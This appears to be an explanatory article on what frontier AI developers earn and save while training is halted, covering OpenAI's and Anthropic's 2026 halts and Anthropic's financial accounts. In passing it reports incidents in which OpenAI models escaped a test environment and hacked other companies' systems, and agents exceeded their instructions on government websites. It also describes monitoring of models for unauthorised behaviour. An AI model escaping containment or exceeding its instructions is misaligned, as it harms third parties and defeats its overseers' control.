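# What a frontier AI developer can still earn and build while training is halted

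## What a training halt stops and what counts as an offset

In a training halt, a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models, stops some or all training of its next frontier model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, halted parts of its training twice in 2026, in the summer and again in September. In November, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, delayed the start of training for its next model. Both companies cited safety as the reason, and both kept selling the models they had already trained.

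A halt costs a developer money chiefly through delay. The next model reaches customers later than planned, possibly after a rival's, and the developer permanently loses some of the sales it would have made. But it can put the computers, staff and cash that the training would have used to other work, such as serving more customers or improving its existing models. Offsets are the extra earnings or savings from this work. How much they are worth depends first on what the halt stops. A long halt to all training would free far more resources than a two-week break in one kind of training, which frees little, but it would also do far more damage.

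### From pretraining to sale

A large language model is a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, software feeds the network very large amounts of text and other data. The network predicts the next small piece of text, and the software shifts the weights slightly to make the correct piece more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2024 podcast that pretraining can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, The Decoder reported. Those figures are two years old, and current runs are probably larger. The chips work as one machine because they have to exchange results throughout the run. Cancelling a run therefore frees a single large block of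 closely connected hardware, along with the researchers who choose the model's design and data and the engineers who keep the cluster running.

A freshly pretrained model is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Post-training turns it into something people will pay for. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning (RL). *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) describes RL as a way to hone a model's reasoning. The model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, so its attempts involve running code or looking things up. RL therefore needs people to write tasks and graders, people to test the results, and secure environments for the model to work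 in.

Inference means running a trained model to answer a user or do a task. Customers buy it through subscriptions or pay by the amount of text the model reads and writes. The work splits into many separate requests, so a developer can spread it over many sites, and its engineers work on making each answer faster and cheaper. Developers also run a lot of inference for themselves. Staff use the newest models to write code, evaluators question them, and every attempt a model makes in an RL run is also inference. A company can therefore stop a large amount of inference without disrupting service to customers.

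The training stages overlap, so while one model is on sale, its successor may be in post-training and the model after that in pretraining. A halt in RL delays the models closest to release, which threatens sales within months. A delay to pretraining doesn't affect those models, but it leaves a gap in releases later, when the delayed model would have been ready to sell.

### The three halts of 2026

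OpenAI described its summer halt in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a statement dated 18 August 2026. The September details come from news agency reports of what the company said, and the November details come from Amodei's essay and coverage of it. In the table, "Astra" refers to a then-unreleased OpenAI model with strong hacking skills, and "alignment" means making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

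| Halt | What stopped | What continued | How long | Stated condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | RL training on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned RL run; many workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity | Smaller-scale training and evaluations; Astra work that met the new security rules; sales of existing models | Two weeks for RL on models meant for release; no end date, as of 18 August, for the rest | For the largest run, tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment; for the other workloads, a move to more secure systems |
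| OpenAI, September 2026 | Tool-using training, evaluation and internal inference on the most capable models | Security testing; sales of existing models | About six days, from 25 September to 1 October | Confidence that additional safeguards were in place |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | The start of pretraining for the next frontier model | Sales of all current models; smaller-scale research and development | At least six weeks, from November to January 2027 | Enough progress on safety and security by January; otherwise a longer delay |

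The summer halt followed an incident in July in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The halt consisted of several stops of different lengths. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, then restored workloads one at a time. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. As Deutscher explains, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Many Astra workloads then had to wait for more secure computing environments, and safety and alignment work got priority.

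Press accounts of the two-week pause disagree on its timing. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described the pause on 18 August as just beginning. According to OpenAI's own text, the two weeks had already passed, and only the largest RL run and the unconverted workloads were still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Fortune (2026) both read it that way. The two-week figure is less important in pricing the halt because it covers work that soon resumed, whereas the company's largest planned RL run had no restart date.

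Not everything that stopped became available for other uses. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had taken "substantial engineering work", so some of the people whose projects had stalled were working to restart them. The company's new monitoring, in which software checks models' activity for signs of unauthorised behaviour, also takes up chips. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference being monitored, or about 20 extra chips for every 100 running a monitored workload. This overhead continues after training resumes, and it is doubtful that it should be counted as part of the halt, since a developer that added the same monitoring without stopping would also need the extra chips.

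September's halt was shorter and, for the most capable models, broader. OpenAI stopped work after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Early coverage suggested a different cause. The Associated Press story in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported the decision alongside a disclosure, made hours earlier on Friday 25 September, that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the research model's incident to 2 September, while other reports give 20 September. The halt lasted about six days, counting from the Associated Press's timing of the decision. Counting from 2 September would give four weeks,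 but would include time before the work stopped.

OpenAI's commercial business continued during those six days, and the company held its annual developer conference in San Francisco on 29 September. But its staff lost the use of their own best models, since KSL lists internal inference among the things that resumed on 1 October. Product work will offset less of a halt if engineers also lose the models they rely on, because they will get less of that work done. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

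No incident triggered Anthropic's delay. Amodei announced it on 30 November and said its purpose was to hold the company to a higher standard of safety, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he would presumably not describe the delay as a halt. It is a halt in the sense used here because it postpones pretraining of the next frontier model. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

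Customers can still buy Anthropic's whole current range, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Smaller-scale research also continues, though more than 100 technical staff have moved to safety and security work. The essay also reports that Anthropic had held back the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch harmful requests. A developer loses sales immediately when it holds back a finished model, whereas postponing pretraining doesn't reduce sales until the new model would have launched, and by then the developer may have made up part of the time.

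These three are not a complete list, since Anthropic had already made temporary changes of pace by the start of September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that those changes were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of ad hoc decisions. Predictability also helps commercially, because a developer that knows in October that its machines will be free from November to January can line up work for them, while one that stops on a Friday night and restarts the following Thursday has little chance to do so.

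### Telling offsets from continuing income

Most of the money a developer takes in during a halt is continuing income, which it would have earned without the halt. Subscribers renew, and businesses keep paying for answers from models that finished training months ago. An offset is a gain that exists only because the halt freed money, staff or computers. To separate the two, we can compare what the developer earns and builds during the halt with what it would have earned and built otherwise, and count only the difference.

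A hypothetical developer sells $100 million of access to its models each month and halts a training run for two months. Its costs for the two months, including rent on all its computers, are $190 million. Without the halt, it would have taken in $200 million and kept $10 million. With the halt, it still takes in the $200 million. It also uses some of its idle compute, the capacity that the halted training would have used, to serve customers it had been turning away, and earns $12 million from them after costs. Its product teams run their tests on other idle machines, which saves $3 million in rent for capacity elsewhere. The developer therefore keeps $25 million. Its continuing income is $200 million, and its offsets are $15 million, the difference between what it keeps with and without the halt.

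Suppose the two-month delay will cost the developer $80 million in later sales. Only $15 million of the $215 million counts as an offset, because the developer would earn the other $200 million with or without the halt. Its net loss, the cost of the halt minus the offsets, is therefore $65 million. Counting the full $215 million as an offset would wrongly show a gain of $135 million.

Continuing income still matters because it pays the $190 million of bills, and so determines whether the developer can survive the halt. A young company with the same idle machines but no sales could earn the same $15 million in offsets and still go bankrupt before training resumed. A claim that a developer "can afford" to halt is usually only about solvency, which is a separate question from net loss. If the halt drives customers away, for instance to a rival's newer model, the lost sales add to the cost of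 the halt and do not reduce the offsets.

Real cases are harder to sort than the invented one. Computer rent can cause the largest mistakes. Developers often hold non-cancellable commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity whether or not they use it. Under such a contract, leaving a machine idle saves no rent, and the developer gets an offset only by using the machine for other work or renting it to someone else. Some apparent savings are only postponed spending. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January with the plan it had in November, it will then pay for much of the electricity it did not use in December.

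Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 went on sale three weeks before Amodei announced the delay, so their sales are continuing income however well they do over the winter. A product released during a halt may also have been planned before it. If engineers from the halted run help finish that product a month early, the offset is only the profit from the extra month. Outsiders can rarely check this, since they would need to see the launch plan from before the halt.

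The smaller-scale research that Anthropic kept going can both reduce the time lost to the halt and offset part of that loss. According to Rojas, Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". To the extent that this research would have gone ahead anyway, it makes the loss smaller from the start, so if it recovers two of the six weeks, the developer has lost four. But if the research moves faster because it now has chips that pretraining would have used, the additional time it recovers is an offset. A recovered week is worth the same to the company either way, but an estimate that counts the same week as both will understate the time lost.

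## Three views of what the offsets are worth

In the invented example, offsets covered $15 million of an $80 million loss, a little under a fifth. Outsiders can't calculate that fraction for a real developer, and they disagree widely about it. Some commentators think a halt costs little, because AI companies now make money more by selling and applying models than by having the biggest one. But Anthropic has told investors that its business depends on keeping up with its rivals' research, which would mean the offsets cover only a small part of the loss. Researchers worried about catastrophic risks point out that much of the work that pays well during a halt also makes AI more capable, so a halt that costs a developer little may not slow AI down much.

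### A halt is affordable

The news site Semafor published the commercial argument on 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to improve their models more slowly. The industry calls this "pacing". In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026), Semafor's technology editor wrote that spending billions on a race to build the biggest and most capable models "may not be the best sales pitch".

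A full argument that a developer can afford to halt training needs three premises. Customers must care more about price and usefulness than about having the best model. The main obstacle to further sales must be getting models into use, so that a more capable model would not add much. And the developer must already earn enough to pay its bills. If all three are true, a developer that stops training for a few months gives up little and can move the freed staff and chips to work that customers will pay for.

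Some evidence supports the first premise. In August 2026 three frontier models came out within about a day, and The New Stack's *Weekly Update*, a software industry newsletter, observed that all three developers advertised on cost because buyers took the capabilities for granted. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had both said they were comfortable letting others lead at the frontier. Their companies want to send each customer's request to whichever model suits it, at a reasonable price. But both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is easy for them to be relaxed about who leads. Siegler left open whether the frontier had become less important or the summer was just a lull.

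Sebastian Mallaby argued for the second premise on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. Armies, governments and companies all have significant difficulty putting a model to work, so a developer needs more than the best model on its own servers. A hospital, for instance, has to connect a model to its records, check its answers and train its staff before it benefits much. A developer could use a halt to help customers do this, which would increase its earnings from the models it already has.

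A company can test the third premise, which is about solvency. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) recommends that, before approving a product launch, a board ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay. The exercise would show which computing bills continue, what the company still owes its customers, and what happens to cash and staff pay. Sharma chose 90 days as a stress test, not as a standard length. A company that passes could still have a large net loss.

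The evidence on price also points to a weakness in the argument. If buyers treat the leading models as interchangeable, they have less reason to buy the newest one, but a rival can also win them over by charging less. A halted developer would have to cut its prices or lose customers, and the income that was supposed to support it through the halt would shrink. Cheap competition also comes from outside the leading American companies. The Chinese model Kimi K3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. When Albergotti (2026) wrote about it in July, in *AI is just software*, US officials were threatening China over the model and an OpenAI employee was urging the White House to stop American companies from using it.

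### The suspicion that slowing down suits the companies

Cynics accept that a halt is affordable and conclude that safety is an excuse. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), first published in The Conversation, lists several ways the leading companies could benefit. They could use a pause to earn back some of the enormous sums they have spent on their existing models. Good new training data is getting harder to find and data centres are hard to build, so a safety pause would also give them a respectable public explanation if their models stopped improving. A pause might delay stricter laws. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could also keep smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, from catching up.

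Siegler reports similar suspicions, including that the companies want to control their spending before selling shares to the public, or have run out of computing capacity. The personal blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) makes the point about income most directly. It responds to Anthropic's statement in June that the world should have the option of pausing, and calls it "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars coming in to want its competitors to stop.

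These motives may be real, but they have little bearing on the offsets, because revenue that would carry on through a pause is continuing income whatever the motive. The blog's argument also depends on competitors pausing. If stopping alone were profitable, the companies could do so without asking for legislation and international agreements. Their insistence on acting together suggests that they expect to lose money by stopping alone, though a cynic could answer that they would make even more if everyone stopped.

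The Conversation's article also contains a reason to doubt its own suspicion. It warns that commercial rivals rarely hold back, and cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Companies that cut corners to avoid falling behind presumably believe that falling behind is expensive.

### Income depends on staying at the frontier

By July 2026, AI industry leaders were becoming more open to a slowdown but thought it too risky for any company to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In this prisoner's dilemma, every developer might prefer that all of them slow down, but each has reason to race whatever its rivals do, either to pull ahead or to keep up. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which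 asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing development.

Anthropic gave its investors a commercial version of this argument in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. It filed the prospectus on 26 October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), draws two claims from it that bear on halts. The first is that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then help to build the next ones. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The second is that Anthropic will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but in Mowshowitz's summary, the other measures have to apply across the industry.

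The loop is already partly in place. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes passages in which Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's own help was much of the reason (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). At that speed, a developer that stopped all research for six weeks would miss about as much progress as it made in twelve weeks a year earlier. If its rivals have sped up as much, it would also fall about twice as far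 behind them as it would have from the same pause a year earlier.

The argument that slower research reduces income depends on customers switching to better models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to paying for enormous amounts of computing capacity, while its customers can leave at any time. If a halt lets a rival get ahead, Anthropic could lose revenue quickly and still owe nearly the same bills. The offsets would shrink at the same time, because many of them come from selling more of the developer's existing models, which customers would want less. This is the strongest reason to think that offsets cover little of the loss.

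Anthropic may have experienced this in 2026. Mowshowitz links its slower revenue growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals' in practical use. Mowshowitz also mentions other possible explanations, including a seasonal dip in use and customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data. Revenue kept growing, so the episode shows at most that a weaker position slows sales growth, not that customers leave in large numbers.

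The prospectus also needs careful reading. Companies list risks liberally in these documents because investors can sue them for leaving out one they knew about. Anthropic also had reason to tell prospective investors that it would keep racing. Mowshowitz thinks it was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

About a month later, Anthropic delayed pretraining without any agreement that its rivals would do the same. The delay is hard to reconcile with a refusal to slow down alone, but it fits the business plan better than it might seem, because the company postponed the part of development that it could most easily make up later. It continued the loop through its smaller-scale research, apart from an experimental two-week wait before new models can help with research.

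The delay also doesn't prove that the loss was small. A company may accept a large loss for reasons other than profit, and Anthropic has unusual freedom to do so. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' financial interests, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. A special share gives its founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, so outside investors would struggle to punish them for a halt. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to serve its mission. If that is right, the decision to halt doesn't show that Anthropic expected the offsets to cover the cost.

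### Amodei's case for slowing down together

A developer could accept that its income depends on keeping up with rivals and still think it can afford a slowdown if they slow down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the United States' lead. He wrote that pacing doesn't mean stopping training or technical progress, but his reasoning also applies to a halt, since a developer loses fewer customers if no rival has a newer model to sell.

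Suppose that, in the earlier example, $60 million of the developer's $80 million loss comes from customers who switch to a rival's newer model, and the other $20 million from customers who would have paid for the new model but have to wait. If all its rivals delay by the same two months, the developer avoids the $60 million loss, which is four times the $15 million it recovers through the offsets. If the offsets are still worth $15 million, its net loss falls from $65 million to $5 million.

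The difficulty is getting everyone to agree. Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first, the embedded evaluators, on its own. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though Amodei acknowledged that some forms of this are legally difficult and would need government support. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. EconoTimes reported that President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown soon after the essay appeared because he feared losing ground to China.

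Anthropic had set similar conditions in June, supporting a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). The company also said it expected to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did so, in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. Verification matters financially as well as for safety, because a developer that can't check whether a rival is secretly training has to plan for losing customers to that rival later, even if both have signed an agreement. An agreement that covers only American companies would also leave a halted developer exposed to competition from cheap Chinese models.

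### A cheap halt achieves little

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the November delay stopped the wrong activity. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that postponing pretraining by six weeks while research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher, but still considers the delay a minor step.

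The group wants a pause in all AI research and development, starting as soon as possible. It argues that nobody is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to make AI that is far more capable than people behave as intended, and that finding out will take many years of slower progress. The United States is nowhere near many years ahead of China, so a safe slowdown probably requires an international agreement. Stopping research now would buy time and show China that the United States is serious about negotiating one. If talks failed and China's leaders were determined to race, the group would want American developers to resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

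Lifland's essay is about risk and gives no monetary estimates, but its argument implies that the offsets also weaken the halt. A developer that uses a halt in pretraining to give its existing model more post-training will have a better product to sell, but also a more capable model. If it builds better coding agents, its own researchers can use them to speed up the next model. Even research that helps Anthropic catch up weakens the halt, since each week the company recovers is a week less of the time the halt was supposed to gain.

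This objection applies mainly to improving models and research tools, and much less to selling what already exists. A developer that uses its idle chips to answer more customers' questions with an unchanged model earns money without making the model more capable. The AI Futures Project has argued for capping the computing power that companies spend on AI R&D, which would leave them free to use the rest for customers. The extra income could pay for faster training after the halt, but a lasting cap would limit that as well.

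Amodei would presumably reply that a halt can achieve more than delay. In September he described current models as an almost endless "gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, and argued that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. A developer that moves staff to safety research during a six-week halt may gain something even if the halt delays capabilities by only three days, though much depends on how they use the time. Lifland is sceptical of the companies' plans to speed up this research with AI, and calls them nebulous.

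The estimate of two to three days also comes from the group's own forecasting model, and presumably depends on how much of AI's progress comes from continuing research rather than larger pretraining runs. If larger runs matter more than the group assumes, postponing one would delay dangerous capabilities by more than two to three days. It would also hurt the developer's business more, because research alone would do less to keep its products competitive.

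### Four questions that would settle much of the dispute

People disagree partly because they have different halts in mind. Someone who thinks a six-week delay to pretraining is affordable can agree with Lifland that it barely slows AI down. It is also consistent to think that a long stop to all research would ruin a company that did it alone, and still want every company to stop. For a halt of a given scope and length, though, the size of the offsets depends largely on four factual questions.

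The value of the offsets depends partly on how long existing models keep earning. If customers keep paying for a model many months after a better one appears, a short halt costs the developer little, but if they leave within weeks, it could lose a large part of its income before training resumes. How long customers stay probably depends on what they use the model for. A company that sorts routine emails can correct the occasional mistake and may prefer a cheap model, while an engineer who leaves an agent running for a day may pay more for the best one, because a single early error can ruin the rest of the work. A developer with many customers like the engineer therefore risks losing more income if it falls behind.

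It also matters how far a developer can improve those models without a new pretraining run, and here the commercial interest conflicts with the safety interest. Large improvements would keep the developer competitive during a halt, which supports the view that halts are affordable, but they would also strengthen Lifland's complaint because capabilities would keep advancing. If the improvements are small, the developer loses more ground and the halt does more to slow AI down.

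Unsold use is the work that existing models could do for customers but don't yet. Some of it is available at once, for example when a developer has been limiting its subscribers' use of a model because it lacks chips. The rest depends on customers changing how they work. Mallaby's point about friction suggests that this second part is large, but the same friction makes it slow to sell. A developer would struggle to connect its models to a hospital's records within a six-week halt, and might not begin to earn from the work until after training had resumed.

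Finally, the developer has to find a customer or an internal use for its idle compute. If chips are as scarce as the cynics' theory about exhausted capacity implies, finding a customer should be easy. But the most likely customer for a large, closely connected cluster is another company that trains AI models, and renting to a rival would move the training rather than stop it. A coordinated halt would prevent that, at least among the companies that took part. It would also leave several developers trying to rent out idle clusters at the same time, after some of the biggest customers had stopped renting.

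## Income from models already trained

A developer that halts training gets most of its income from models it has already trained. Until October 2026, outsiders could only guess what such models earned and what they cost to run. Anthropic's prospectus and the third-quarter results the company added on 2 November allow a rough estimate for that developer. Nearly all of this money is continuing income, which pays the bills during a halt but doesn't reduce the net loss.

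### How a model earns and what it costs to serve

Anthropic earns most of its money by charging for tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model reads and writes. The research firm Sacra's profile of the company, *Anthropic*, lists prices per million tokens. Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 for input and $10 for output, Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, and Fable 5.1 costs $10 and $50. Output costs more because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time, which uses the chips for longer.

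Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a bug in a large program, and the agent reads two million tokens of code and writes 100,000. At list prices, the job costs $10 with Opus 5.5 and $25 with Fable 5.1. A single task can therefore bring in as much as a month's basic subscription, and revenue can grow quickly without new customers. Usage charges came to $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of Anthropic's revenue.

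Subscriptions brought in the other 21%. Individuals pay $20 a month for the basic plan and $100 or $200 for plans with higher limits. Each plan's price stays the same however much a subscriber uses the model, so the developer profits most from those who use it little. Large businesses usually combine the two methods, paying from $20 a month for each employee's account plus a charge for tokens.

Many businesses buy Claude through a cloud provider they already use. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays these companies, but it may keep less of each dollar earned this way than of a dollar from a direct customer. OpenAI also earns money from advertising, which it began showing in ChatGPT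 in February 2026. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by August the company expected ads to bring in about $1 billion a year.

A developer pays for a model's training once, but the cost of serving it rises with use. Each token takes time on expensive chips, which also need electricity, cooling and a building. During a halt, the developer can still lower serving costs by caching text that the model processes repeatedly, grouping requests so that the chips are rarely idle, or making the model itself more efficient.

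### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic spent far more on computing than it earned at the start of 2025 and still spent more than it earned at the end of the year, but this changed completely in 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put its compute and infrastructure costs at about $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, when revenue was only $376 million. In the last quarter, Anthropic made less than 70 cents in sales for each dollar it spent on compute, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

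| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 | Profit of $974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 | Loss of $567 million |

Compute spending per dollar of revenue could have fallen from $2.51 to $0.48 without serving becoming cheaper. Suppose that serving cost 25 cents per dollar of revenue in both quarters. It would have cost about $90 million in early 2025, leaving $850 million of compute for research, and $2.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, leaving $2.7 billion. Research compute would have tripled, but revenue grew about thirtyfold, so the ratio would still have fallen to $0.48.

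Anthropic went back to an operating loss in the third quarter, which the company attributed mainly to two expenses (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and it recorded $2.0 billion for matching its employees' donations to charity. The donation charge used no cash, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

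The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, but this had little to do with selling models. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that $94.3 billion of it comes from notes and similar contracts that will turn into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of the shares it owed, and accounting rules treat that rise as a loss. Over the same nine months, the company's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, and it earned $2.4 billion in interest on its savings. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so a six-week halt does not threaten its survival.

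Anthropic's revenue rose again in October. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a run rate of $81 billion, from a filing in which the company also warned that its growth may slow. A run rate is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so this implies about $6.75 billion a month, compared with an average of $5.65 billion in the third quarter. If sales stayed at that level, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20 billion.

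### Whether the existing models pay their way

Anthropic's compute costs cover both research and serving models to customers, and the quarterly figures do not separate the two. Sacra therefore cautions that revenue divided by compute "does not establish a gross margin", the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. The distinction matters because a developer whose revenue barely covers the cost of serving its models would have little left to pay its staff during a halt.

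Outside figures for Anthropic's gross margin differ widely. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated before the prospectus came out that the margin was about 44% in the second quarter. On the revenue Anthropic later reported, that would mean direct costs of $6.5 billion, more than the company spent on compute for all purposes, so the true margin was higher unless fees to cloud partners and other direct costs were large. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a much higher figure. If the 85% is what remains of revenue after serving costs, serving cost 15 cents per dollar of revenue and accounted for about 31% of the second quarter's compute.

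From the first quarter to the second, Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion and its compute spending by $2.2 billion, or 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. If Anthropic didn't cut its research computing, it spent no more than 32 cents on serving customers for each extra dollar. At that rate, serving all its customers would have taken about two thirds of its compute spending. The true share could be higher if Anthropic started the quarter with spare machines, since it could have served some of the new demand without paying for more.

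The next table shows what Anthropic would have had left if serving had taken 30% or 70% of its compute. The lower figure is close to what an 85% margin implies, and the higher is slightly above the two thirds just calculated. "Other expenses" are everything except compute, including salaries and the donation charge.

| | Second quarter, serving 30% | Second quarter, serving 70% | Third quarter, serving 30% | Third quarter, serving 70% |
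|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of serving | $1.7 billion | $3.9 billion | $3.0 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Revenue left after serving | $9.9 billion | $7.7 billion | $14.0 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Left after other expenses too | $4.9 billion | $2.6 billion | $6.3 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Research compute | $3.9 billion | $1.7 billion | $6.9 billion | $3.0 billion |

Under both assumptions, revenue from the existing models covered the cost of serving them and all of Anthropic's other expenses. Revenue exceeded the entire compute bill by $7.1 billion in the third quarter, so it would have covered serving even if every chip had been used for customers. The split of compute between serving and other uses matters more for how much the company has left for research and how many machines a halt could free.

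During a halt, Anthropic would still owe money under most of its computing contracts, and its other research would continue even if it stopped a pretraining run, so it wouldn't keep the whole surplus. The surplus is better understood as money for machines whose contracts the company can't cancel.

It is harder to tell whether the models have also earned back the cost of creating them. From January 2025 to March 2026, Anthropic spent roughly $11 billion on compute of every kind. In the following six months, its revenue exceeded its compute bill by $13 billion, but it spent nearly all of that on staff and other expenses. Some staff sold and supported existing models while others built the next ones, so the accounts can't show how much any one model has earned back. This matters less than it seems for a decision about halting, because the developer can't recover past training costs by training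 more.

### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI's existing models earn less than Anthropic's, and its expenses are much higher. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up almost 50% from $6.7 billion in the second (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the previous quarter. Anthropic made a profit of 15 cents per dollar of revenue on its own adjusted measure, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation charge.

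The comparison isn't exact because the two companies count sales through partners differently. Anthropic counts everything customers pay through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. If a customer spends $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20, the first method gives revenue of $100 and the second $80, though the developer keeps $80 either way. So Anthropic's lead in revenue is probably smaller than it looks. But the difference in method can't explain a loss of $10.9 billion, because it changes revenue and costs by the same amount.

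OpenAI's large loss doesn't mean that it loses money on each answer, because its spending also covers training future models, as Anthropic's does, and serving people who use ChatGPT for free. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which became public through press reports, list the cost of revenue separately, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The company had revenue of $13.07 billion that year and total costs of $34 billion. Quarterly accounts in the same form would show how much its existing models earn before research costs.

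During a halt, OpenAI would need investors' money sooner than Anthropic would. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI loses about $5 billion every six weeks. It would lose most of that without a halt too, but investors might be less willing to cover the losses if they expected the next model to be late.

OpenAI's third quarter is nevertheless good evidence that sales can continue while training stops. The quarter included the two-week pause in August and most of the six-day halt in September, and OpenAI's largest planned RL run was on hold for at least part of the summer. Revenue grew much faster than in the spring. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes this to demand for the company's newer models and its products for businesses. Those models came from earlier training, so we can't infer from the quarter's revenue what the interrupted runs would have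 earned later.

### Models trained but not yet released

A developer can also launch new models during a halt if it has already trained them. Release always comes some time after training ends, because staff first test the model for dangerous abilities, build safeguards and prepare the products that will use it. OpenAI was assessing Astra's hacking skills in August, before customers could use it, and Anthropic held back new models in 2026 while it improved its misuse filters. The leading developers therefore usually have a better model than the ones they sell.

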